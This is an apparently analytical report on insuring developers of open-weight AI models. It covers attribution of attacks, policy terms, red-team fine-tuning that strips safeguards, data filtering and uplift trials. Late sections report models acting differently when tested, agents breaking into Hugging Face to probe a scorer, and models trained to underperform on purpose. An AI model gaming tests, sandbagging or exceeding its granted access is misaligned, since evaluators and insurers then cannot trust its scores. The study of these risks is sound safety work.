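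An index still needs a definition of "AI-attributed". A reader of AI Frontiers raised this objection to the proposal, asking what would happen if a human willingly helped an AI system, if systems from several companies worked together, or if someone used AI to get a biological weapon and then set it off himself. The last example is close to the standard case for an open-weight model, where a person makes the decisions and the model helps.

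The drafter therefore has to say how much help from the model is enough to trigger coverage. A policy could cover only attacks that the attacker could not have carried out with the other tools available when the developer released the model. This matches the idea of marginal risk, but it requires proof of what would have happened without the model, and an insurer could contest that in almost every case. A better test is probably whether the model gave substantial technical help with a necessary step of the attack. The insurer would then pay for some attacks that would have happened anyway, but it can allow for that in the premium.

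AI Frontiers proposes combining triggers, so that the money goes into escrow after a measured event and is released when a court finds liability. Escrow would keep the money safe during the lawsuit, but victims would still have to wait, and if they couldn't identify the model, the money would presumably go back to the investors. One improvement would be to release a small share immediately for emergency relief, whatever the court later decides.

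### Showing which model the attacker used

Any trigger that depends on a particular developer's liability requires evidence connecting that developer's model to the harm. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of the model's use, but other people sometimes do.

The attacker's own computer is the best source of evidence. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines. Those attackers used cloud services such as Claude Code and Gemini, but a machine running an open-weight model might hold similar records as well as the weights. Investigators have to find the machine first, and in the power company case they never did.

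Malware can also contain the name of the model it uses. Akamai's *What We Do in the Shadow (AI)* explains that a program sending a request to a hosted model normally includes the model's name. The LameHug malware, for example, called a model on Hugging Face to generate commands to run on the victim's computer. Investigators may then find the name in the malware's code, and the hosting company may have a record of the request. An attacker who runs the weights on his own hardware leaves no record with a host.

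The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying publicly reachable computers that ran open models through Ollama, a tool for self-hosting models. *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (Newsmax, 2026) reports that they found hundreds of cases where someone had removed a model's guardrails. They could read the operator's standing instructions for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harmful activity. An insurer could commission similar scans to see which altered versions are spreading, but the scans would not show who had used a model in a particular attack, and they would miss every machine that isn't exposed to the internet.

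Published weights have one advantage when investigating claims. Trout and colleagues suggest that claims staff could rerun prompts on the underlying model to find out whether the model or the customer's software caused a failure. With open weights, any expert can run this test on an exact copy of the original release, even years later, and the victims' experts can repeat it. The experts would still need the attacker's prompts and, ideally, the attacker's altered version of the model.

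Altered versions of a model are the hardest to define in a policy. Düzgün's scan covered about 3.27 million public repositories, and there are private copies as well. A digital fingerprint of the file can prove that a copy is identical to the original, but any fine-tuning changes the fingerprint. People also combine the weights of several models into one. If an attacker used a model merged from three companies' models, all three developers could argue, perhaps with some justification, that the dangerous ability came from one of the others.

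A single attack can also use more than one model without merging them. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a program that queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google Gemini before choosing its next action. The makers of several of those models also publish open weights, so a future version could run partly on private copies.

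A policy can specify in advance what evidence will be enough for a claim, though it can't supply evidence that is missing. It could cover any model derived from the published weights and accept an independent panel's finding that the attacker more likely than not used one. If that model was a merger of several others, the parent models' insurers could split the payout equally. Equal shares would be crude, but better for victims than several years of litigation over how much each parent model contributed.

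### One event or many

An insurance policy's aggregation clause defines when separate losses count as a single event. If a hundred people attack a hundred targets with the same model, for example, the clause determines whether the insurer has suffered one loss or a hundred. Trout and colleagues call these clauses "famously fraught" and note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two.

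The answer can favour either the developer or the insurer. In the example policy, the developer bears the first $100 million of losses from each event, and the insurer then pays up to $1 billion. Suppose there is no cap on the insurer's total payout across events.

| Attacks using one model | Insurer pays if they are one event | Insurer pays if each is separate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attacks causing $300 million each | $1 billion | $2 billion |
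| 30 attacks causing $80 million each | $1 billion | Nothing |

In the first row, victims do better if the attacks count as separate, because the full limit applies to each one. In the second row, they get nothing if the attacks count as separate, because no single attack exceeds $100 million. If the clause were vague, each side would wait until after the attacks and then argue for the reading that suited it.

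To decide whether several losses count as one, courts have traditionally looked at whether they were close together in time and place. Trout and colleagues think these tests work poorly for digital harm. They suggest naming the unifying factor in the policy, for instance by stating whether losses from similar false outputs count as one loss if a single bad dataset caused them. For open weights, a drafter could group losses by attacker, altered version or release, but the attacker is often unknown and investigators may not recover the altered version.

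The release is the most workable choice and the only one of the three that the developer controls. All harm from one set of published weights would then share a single limit, so the insurer would know the most it could lose on that model. But the first large attack could use up the limit and leave nothing for people harmed a year later. A law could require the developer to buy a new limit after a payout, but the price would be very high by then.

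Insurers of businesses that use AI can avoid some of this accumulation by excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues suggest. A developer's catastrophe policy can't exclude these losses, because it exists to cover harm from the underlying model.

### How long the cover lasts

Weil wants policies to run for a year and to cover the developer's whole business rather than particular models. He compares them with insurance for workplace injuries, where the insurer bases the premium on estimated payroll and adjusts it at the end of the year. The existing policy would cover ordinary model updates, but a major change, such as publishing the weights of a closed model, would require the insurer to reassess the developer.

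A one-year policy suits a closed model, because the risk largely ends if the company shuts the service down. Now suppose a developer publishes weights in 2027, renews its policy twice and goes bankrupt in 2030. In 2032 someone uses a copy to attack a power company. Some liability policies cover harm that happens during the policy year, and others cover claims that victims make during it. Neither kind would pay, because the developer had no policy in 2032.

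Annual renewal also lets an insurer leave when its cover matters most. If researchers discover in the second year that cheap fine-tuning makes the model far more dangerous, the insurer can raise the price steeply or refuse to renew. The developer can't respond by making the published copies safer. It might have been more careful in 2027 if it had expected those increases, but a start-up that doubts it will still exist in five years has little reason to think about them.

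The developer could instead buy cover once, at release, for all harm the weights might later cause. It would then face the full price while it could still decide not to publish, and the policy would stay in force even if the company closed. But the insurer would be promising to pay for attacks made with tools and training methods that nobody has invented yet, and it could not change the terms. Insurers probably would not sell such a policy without an end date. A term of perhaps ten years seems defensible, because newer open models will usually have overtaken the insured one by then, and the old copies will add little to what attackers can do.

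A third arrangement is a fund that developers pay into when they release a model. If twenty developers each paid $50 million, the fund would hold $1 billion. It doesn't need an insurer willing to estimate risks far into the future, and the developers' creditors can't touch the money if the fund is legally separate. However, it can never pay out more than it holds, which in this example is a third of the loss from the power company attack. It would also be least able to pay in its early years, when few developers had contributed. The fund could base each developer's payment on the model's test results, and return part of the money if no catastrophe occurred within a set period.

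A fixed term bought at release fits open weights best of these arrangements, provided that insurers will sell it at an affordable price. The developer could keep an annual policy for the rest of its business. A fund would be more useful for harm that emerges after the term ends or after earlier claims use up the limit.

### Conditions before and after release

The insurer of a closed model can attach conditions that apply throughout the policy. Trout and colleagues propose repeating performance tests or simulated attacks as often as every quarter, with a full audit each year and time for customers to fix what the auditors find. They also want model providers to share data with insurers, including how often their filters block requests and whether a customer has switched the filters off. If something goes wrong, specialists can isolate the system or return it to an earlier version. Weil adds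 that an insurer can make continued cover depend on fixing new safety problems.

Publishing the weights removes most of these powers, and licence rules are a weak substitute. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited this. An insurer could ask for a strict licence but shouldn't give much of a discount for one.

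A developer can still perform some duties after releasing the weights. It can keep the original weights and its test records for later claims, retest the model as new methods of attack appear, publish improved versions, warn users and ask hosting sites to remove dangerous variants. The insurer can also use the retests to see when the risk has changed. These measures do little to stop an attacker who already has a copy.

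The important conditions therefore have to apply before release, and the strictest would delay cover until the model has passed agreed tests. Insurers already often base decisions about covering AI risks on simulations that measure how likely errors are, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. For open weights, the policy should also identify the exact file that the testers examined, so that a developer can't test one version and publish another. Özcan and colleagues explain that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models similarly encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling users about the risks.

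The insurer could also require staged access. The developer would first offer the model through its own service, then give the weights to a few vetted researchers, and publish them only if neither stage revealed a serious problem. During the first stage the developer has logs, so the insurer can see attempted misuse that would be invisible later. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because a capable attacker who expects the weights to be published in six months may wait for them.

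A compulsory delay would give defenders time to repair the weaknesses a model can find, as Anthropic tried to do by restricting Mythos. Open models already arrive after closed ones of similar ability. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lag was between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task, though they add that the gap has narrowed. An insurer could use that interval to study how people had misused the closed models. If competitors were about to publish equally capable weights, the developer would lose customers by waiting and the public would be little safer.

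The drafter must also decide what happens if the developer breaks a condition. A compulsory policy should still pay the victims and let the insurer recover the money from the developer. Insurers would normally want to refuse the claim, but if a developer falsified its test results, the families left without heating would then go uncompensated for a fraud they had no part in. Under a policy that pays regardless, the insurer bears the risk that the developer can't repay it, so it has a strong reason to check the tests before the weights are released.

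| Clause | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Covered event | Failures and misuse of the developer's service | Misuse by strangers, including with altered copies |
| Trigger | Proven loss | Proven loss, with a measured event releasing emergency money early |
| Attribution | The developer's logs | Evidence from attackers' machines, malware and hosts, under rules agreed in advance |
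| Aggregation | A named cause, such as one faulty update | All harm from one release, under a single limit |
| Duration | Annual renewal | A fixed term of years, bought at release |
| Conditions | Monitoring, fixes and withdrawal throughout | Tests, staged access and delay before release; records, retests and warnings after it |

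## Testing a model whose safeguards can be removed

An insurance policy for an open-weight model depends heavily on tests done before release. Developers of open models have often estimated the danger by measuring how often the released model refuses unsafe requests. That measure is reasonable for a closed model, but it can be badly misleading for an open one.

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts to get a closed model's help with serious crimes. The safeguards let 1% through, and the model helps effectively each time, so 100 attempts succeed. Better safeguards that let through only 0.1% would cut that number to 10. Now suppose the developer publishes the weights and the attackers use a copy without safeguards. All 10,000 requests reach the model, so the number that succeed depends only on its abilities, however good the original safeguards were. If it can help effectively in one case out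 of twenty, 500 attempts succeed, and if it lacks the relevant abilities, none do.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss-120b long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored about zero because it always refused to answer, and an insurer that saw only this result would have thought the model harmless. A version that the researchers had altered beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%.

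The insurer needs to know what the released model can do, what it could do after an attacker modifies it, and how much effort it takes to remove its safeguards. The insurer also needs to know how much the model adds to the capabilities of existing models, and whether it helps real people do things they otherwise couldn't.

### What the released model can do

Capability tests measure a model's knowledge and skill. Many use harmless tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones, so that refusals don't hide the model's abilities.

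Wallace and colleagues introduced TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. They then described what would happen if someone made a mistake in one step, and the model had to find the mistake. The final set had 52 procedures with three questions each, and twelve other PhD scientists answered one question per procedure for comparison. gpt-oss-120b did significantly better on this test than three rival open models, but it remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures generally.

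Other tests are less reassuring. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) cites a test of practical virology problems on which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. A novice with an excellent plan may still fail if the model can't work out why an experiment went wrong. An insurer should therefore ask for a separate score for each stage of an attack, because an average over several tests would hide differences between stages.

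To test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, Wallace and colleagues used puzzles in which the model breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. They also used five simulated networks, where an attack requires a series of connected steps. Every model they tested on the networks, including OpenAI's closed model o3, scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers expected a human professional to solve all five.

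An underwriter who read that result in August 2025 might have concluded that open models posed little catastrophic cyber risk. Eight months later, Anthropic announced Mythos, which has the hacking abilities described earlier. Mythos is a closed model, but open models have tended to catch up with closed ones, so the insurer should put an expiry date on any capability score.

### What an attacker could turn it into

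An attacker can train a published model further, so its scores on release day are only a lower bound on what it can do. Wallace and colleagues tried to find the upper bound for gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could improve an existing model but couldn't build a comparable one from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they made versions that almost never refused and were as good at biology or hacking as they could make them.

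They found they could remove the refusals without making the model less capable. In biology, the altered model improved substantially, partly because it now answered questions it had previously refused. It scored below o3 on every internal test except one, where it was one point ahead. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was roughly level with o3. In hacking, the extra training made little difference and the model stayed behind o3. Most of its failures there came from problems unrelated to hacking knowledge, such as giving up on promising approaches too early or wasting time on slow commands.

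OpenAI had already judged o3 below the level it calls High, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model didn't reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

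The real upper bound may be higher. The researchers had fairly little specialist data, and their hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, and other work suggests that better software for organising long tasks improves performance. OpenAI was also judging its own product, so an insurer would want outside testers to repeat the work.

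Few developers publish anything comparable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examines the documentation for ten model families, the most downloaded 2025 release from each of ten leading organisations. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of altered versions. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in a few sentences, and none mentioned training the model to resist alteration or releasing it in stages. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it, but an insurer can't give credit for tests it hasn't seen.

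A discount for good results could also tempt developers to test gently, because a half-hearted attempt to alter a model will make it look safer than a serious attempt would. The insurer should therefore set a minimum budget and skill level for the test, and treat anything weaker as incomplete. Setting that minimum will take some work, because no standard procedure exists. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the results depend on which attack the testers choose and how they configure it, and a safeguard that resists one kind of alteration can fail against another.

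### How much effort the safeguards withstand

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* acknowledges that an attacker can undo the safeguards of any open model with enough data and training. An insurer can still ask how much effort that takes. A safeguard that can be removed in an afternoon deserves no discount, but one that takes a specialist team several months to remove may deserve one, because fewer attackers will manage it.

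Most safeguards have done badly on this measure. Their developers often report that a model withstood hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same safeguards, even the best last only several hundred training steps (small updates to the weights).

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, one on the full collection of text and others on a collection without documents related to biological threats. The filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then trained the finished models on the missing subject to see how quickly they would learn it.

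The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what the best existing methods had withstood. Retraining on unrelated text, which quickly undid another kind of safeguard, did not restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, and the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

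This is encouraging for insurers because the protection lasts after a stranger downloads the model, but it has large gaps. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Adding a second safeguard helped there, but none of the defences withstood a combined attack. The models were also small and relatively weak, and larger ones may learn more from what the filter misses.

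O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure factual knowledge, which is very different from measuring whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46% on the original version of the test, so the researchers removed questions that a model could guess from the answers alone.

Filtering has not always worked. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss, roughly halving several biology-related datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biological ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that filtering works best for whole fields of science, and less well for narrow topics or general behaviors such as refusing harmful requests. Nobody yet knows whether it can work for hacking, where attackers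 and defenders need much the same knowledge. An insurer could reasonably offer a discount for well-tested filtering against biological misuse, but not for filtering against cyberattacks.

The insurer should also ask how much money, time and skill each attack required, because a number of training steps is hard to interpret. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or roughly $100 if each chip costs $3 an hour to rent. A filter that survives a $100 attack will discourage casual misuse, but the attacker OpenAI imagined could spend at least 10,000 times as much.

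### What the release adds to existing risk

The second question OpenAI considered before releasing gpt-oss was its marginal risk, meaning the risk it would add to that of existing open models. Wallace and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of these three open models scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but its lead was modest. On SecureBio's tests, it averaged about three to five points more than the DeepSeek model with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues probably overstated this lead, because they hadn't altered the other models in the same way.

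A rating based only on marginal risk can fail over a series of releases. Suppose an insurer rates a release as low risk if it raises the best score among open models by no more than five points, and experts expect a model scoring 70 to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon.

| Release | Best open score before | Score of the new model | Points added | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 54 | 4 | Low |
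| B | 54 | 59 | 5 | Low |
| C | 59 | 63 | 4 | Low |
| D | 63 | 68 | 5 | Low |
| E | 68 | 72 | 4 | Low |

Open models have passed the danger level without any developer ever receiving a bad rating. Wallace and colleagues warn about this possibility and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. An insurer could also measure every release against a fixed starting point, such as the best open model on the day the scheme began. Model E would then have added 22 points.

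Marginal ratings also reward developers for waiting. If one release raised the top score among open models from 60 to 72, its developer would pay a high premium, but a competitor that published an equally dangerous model a month later would pay a low one. If the first developer were abroad and not subject to the mandate, every insured developer could then publish a comparable model at a low premium.

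Another reason for insurers not to rely on marginal risk is that a model can add nothing to total risk and still produce claims. Suppose five equally capable open models are available, attackers choose among them at random, and the expected loss from all their attacks is $12 million a year. A sixth model of the same ability leaves the total at $12 million, so its marginal risk is zero. But attackers use it in one attack out of six, so its insurer should expect claims of $2 million a year.

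An insurer could avoid those claims with a clause limiting cover to attacks that were impossible without the insured model. But if all six policies had this clause, none would ever pay, because the attacker could always have used one of the other five models. The absolute score is therefore the better guide to claims, though the marginal comparison is more useful to a government deciding whether to block a release.

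The result of a marginal comparison also depends on which models count as already available. If they include closed models, almost any open release looks harmless, even though an attacker using a closed model has to get past its safeguards repeatedly without losing access. An attacker with downloaded weights doesn't have that problem.

Open models have usually trailed closed ones by months. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives a lag of 6 to 12 months, citing research from 2024 and 2025. The lag varies by subject. The altered gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's biology tests about four months after o3's release, but it was still behind o3 in hacking.

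Özcan and colleagues describe a case with almost no lag between closed and open-weight models. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July 2025, DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure general ability, so they don't show that R1 was equally dangerous.

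All these estimates are old for a policy written in late 2026, so an underwriter should ask for a current one for each type of harm. The lag between closed and open models gives insurers some warning, because a dangerous ability in today's best closed models may appear in open ones within a year.

### Whether the model helps real people

A model can answer expert questions correctly and still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. Researchers measure that help directly with uplift trials, which compare people who have access to a model with people who don't.

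*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

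Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The researchers pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

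The trial doesn't rule out that the models could help an attacker. The researchers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and better tools may help more. An insurer should therefore consider the upper end of the range as well as the central estimate.

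Zhang and colleagues tested novices on computer tasks and got a very different result. Their 57 novices answered biology questions and solved problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest task. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and on three of the four tests with an expert comparison, they beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did even better alone, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could have. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This study has weaknesses too. For instance, ten people did all the written tests, and a few participants found some of the questions online.

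Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so their results probably differ mostly because of the tasks. AI helped novices a great deal with finding and using information, but much less with practical work. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise wrong answers or know what to ask next. An insurer that used only computer-based tests could overestimate what a novice can do in a laboratory, but the gap may narrow as models get better at guiding practical work.

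In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked for Amazon's Nova AI team, focus on deciding in advance what counts as dangerous help. They asked non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used ordinary internet search, another used the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

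Some AI-assisted plans included instructions that the graders considered as good as an expert's. But the researchers confirmed a material increase in ability only for radiological attacks. The participants planned attacks without carrying out any of the steps, so the results may not apply to practical work. For insurance, the main lesson is to set the threshold before the trial. Otherwise, a developer could see the results and then choose a definition of danger that its model doesn't meet.

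All three trials studied novices, which leaves a large gap in the evidence for cyber insurance. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to work on a larger scale. A trial relevant to the attack on the power company would have to recruit experienced security professionals and measure how much faster they worked with the model.

An insurer can't realistically demand a new laboratory trial for every release. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results the following February, when newer models were already available. It would be more practical to run occasional trials with the best closed models and apply the results to open models that later reach similar scores. The insurer would need to leave a margin for error, because two models with the same score may differ in how well they help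 a beginner.

### How open a release the results justify

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. They also want government AI safety institutes to lead work on risk thresholds and testing methods. They point to the UK institute's idea of a safety case, in which a developer makes precise claims about safety and supports them with evidence and argument.

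An insurer could adapt the idea by covering full release only if the altered model stays well below the danger level. It could cover access for vetted researchers if the model comes close to that level, and only a monitored service if the model exceeds it.

Technical methods for making a model partly open are still immature. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and it is unclear how much harder a larger part would be to reconstruct. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also considers encrypting the weights, but current methods work only for models more than a thousand times smaller than gpt-oss-120b. For now, developers using the middle tier must rely mostly on choosing carefully who gets access.

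The opposing view is that developers should be free to publish even the most capable models unless there is strong evidence against it. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that an enforced gap between open and closed models would leave everyone dependent on a few companies for an essential technology and prevent users from adapting the best models to local needs. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 models derived from Meta's Llama and 160,000 derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

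The commentary also points out that other organisations can stop an attack. For example, companies that sell custom DNA can control who gets it, and security firms can fix software flaws. It argues that even the best models of the time gave criminals only negligible advantages. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports that claim, but the much larger gains that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks count against it.

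The two sides disagree mainly about who should bear the burden of uncertainty. Tiered release requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough, while the commentary's approach requires anyone who wants to restrict the model to show that it is too dangerous. Insurance doesn't avoid this disagreement, because insurers charge more when they are unsure, so a new open model at the frontier would be expensive to cover even if it later proved harmless.

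The objection is strongest against a fixed delay for every open model, which would hold back harmless releases along with dangerous ones, and much weaker against testing. The commentary allows for requiring developers, if necessary, to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. Supporters of the commentary and of tiered release could therefore ask for much the same evidence, even if they disagreed about what to do with an ambiguous result.

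### The underwriter's test file

An underwriter should ask for the evidence in one file and treat a missing item as a bad result, since developers could otherwise save money by not looking for problems. The full results could be useful to attackers, so the insurer has to store them securely. OpenAI published only a general description of how it altered gpt-oss, and it didn't release the altered versions. The file should contain:

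1. The digital fingerprint of the exact weights that the testers examined, with the date of each test.
2. Capability scores for each type of attack and each stage of it, alongside scores for human experts. The file should count refusals separately from wrong answers.
3. Scores for the most dangerous versions the testers could make, with their budget, skills and time, and the name of whoever did the work.
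4. The cost of defeating each safeguard in money, time and skill, as measured by someone other than its inventor. The tests should include ordinary retraining and cases where the user supplies the dangerous information.
5. A comparison with the best open models available, after equal effort to alter them, and with a fixed starting point that doesn't move as new models appear.
6. An uplift trial of this model or a similar one, with a threshold set in advance and the full range of uncertainty. For cyberattacks, the participants should include professionals.
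7. A list of what nobody tested, and of any tests that the developer started and abandoned.
8. An expiry date for the results, and a plan for retesting if the release is late or if someone discovers a better way of altering models.

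## Deciding who runs the tests and how far to trust a score

Once a good score lowers the premium, a developer gains by raising the score, whether or not the model becomes safer. If a better score saves $10 million, the developer could spend $1 million training the model to pass one specific test and still come out $9 million ahead. So even an underwriter who has all the test results has to decide how far to trust them.

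### How scores mislead

Gallagher Re, the broker where Pocock works, warned in a June 2026 report on AI evaluation that the standard tests, known as benchmarks, are "not designed to predict real-world loss," according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). One reason is that developers increasingly train models on the test material. A model that has seen the questions will do much better on them than on new questions of the same difficulty, so testers can detect the problem by writing new questions and comparing the scores.

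If test questions leak, the effect on a model's score depends on what the test measures. A model trained on the requests in a refusal test will look safer than it is, while one trained on the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge will look more dangerous, and its developer will pay too much. A developer that has seen the knowledge test could also train the model to get those questions wrong without removing the underlying ability. The insurer should therefore keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

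Faulty tasks are another problem. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding ability. These made up just over a quarter of the benchmark, and OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about one task in six across the whole benchmark, even if all the others were sound. Such faults make a model look less capable than it is, which hurts the developer's reputation on a coding leaderboard but would earn it a discount on a test of hacking ability. Testers can find these faults by reading the failed attempts, but developers have little reason to do so when failure lowers the premium.

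Some models also behave differently when a task looks like a test. Testers can check for this by disguising the same task as ordinary work and comparing the results, or by reading the model's written reasoning for references to being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The testing organisation METR investigated and reported that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. An insurer that used such an evaluation would have to consider that the model, as well as the developer, might game the test.

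Weak attempts to draw out a model's abilities are harder to spot, because the only sign may be that another team gets a much higher score with better tools or more time. The cost of a test is a rough guide to how hard the testers tried. Risk & Insurance reports that running one broad set of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. An insurer can easily afford that, but it is about 1/200 of the minimum budget OpenAI assumed for a hypothetical attacker when it tested gpt-oss, and it doesn't include any retraining.

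Even a sound result goes out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without help is doubling roughly every four months, an eightfold increase between annual tests. Published weights don't change, but the tools and training methods that people use with them do. Defenders also have less time to respond to newly disclosed software flaws, which makes a model that can exploit those flaws more dangerous. Gallagher Re cites data showing that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026.

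Even an accurate test can't help an insurer charge the best models different premiums if they all score close to the maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scores about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores about 98% on the coding test HumanEval. Pocock, quoted in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026), complains more broadly that benchmarks measure performance in controlled conditions, whereas insurers want to know how models fail, how often, and whether many would fail together. He also worries that developers chasing the same narrow scores will make their models more alike, which would increase accumulation risk.

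### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a model to help with an attack, and the model refuses every time. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and at higher rates the chance would be even smaller. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%.

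For *n* attempts, the highest plausible failure rate *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Unless *n* is very small, *p* is close to 3/*n*.

| Attempts, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An attacker who makes 300 attempts against a model with a 1% failure rate has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

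The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers reworded one request 300 times, they have learned little more than whether that request works. The result also applies only to attacks like those the testers tried, while real attackers look for the kind of request that gets through. Even if the model refused every request in the test, that doesn't show how altered copies would respond.

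The same arithmetic applies to tests of dangerous ability. In OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, every model scored zero on the five simulated networks unless it received hints. If those five were a random sample of the networks an attacker might target, the result would still be compatible with a model that could break into 45% of them. The testers would need more networks, because repeating the test on the same five wouldn't help much.

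Selective reporting makes a clean result even weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1%, and a developer hires five testers who each make 300 attempts. There is a 22% chance that at least one tester will see no failures, and the developer can submit only that tester's report. With twenty testers, the chance rises to 63%. This can happen even if every tester is honest and competent, so the underwriter's file has to list abandoned tests.

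### Choosing the tester

| Tester | Main advantage | What it loses if the score is too generous |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best and can test it earliest | Some reputation, and damages up to what it can pay |
| Auditor chosen by the developer | Sees the model from outside | Some reputation, but being strict may lose it the client |
| Licensed IVO | Has met a government's standards | Its licence, if the government notices |
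| Insurer | Can refuse cover or change the price | Claims, up to the policy limit and its own capital |
| Government institute | Can use secret information and has nothing to sell | Public trust, but no money |

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private body that a government licenses to check whether AI developers meet safety outcomes the government has set. The law professor Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Its supporters argue that private experts understand the technology better than legislators do, and that competition will keep their standards up to date.

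Weil expects competition to have the opposite effect if developers choose and pay their own IVOs. He compares them to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities could choose whichever agency would rate them most favourably. A government could withdraw the licence of an IVO that was too lenient, but to recognise leniency it would need much of the technical expertise it relies on IVOs to provide.

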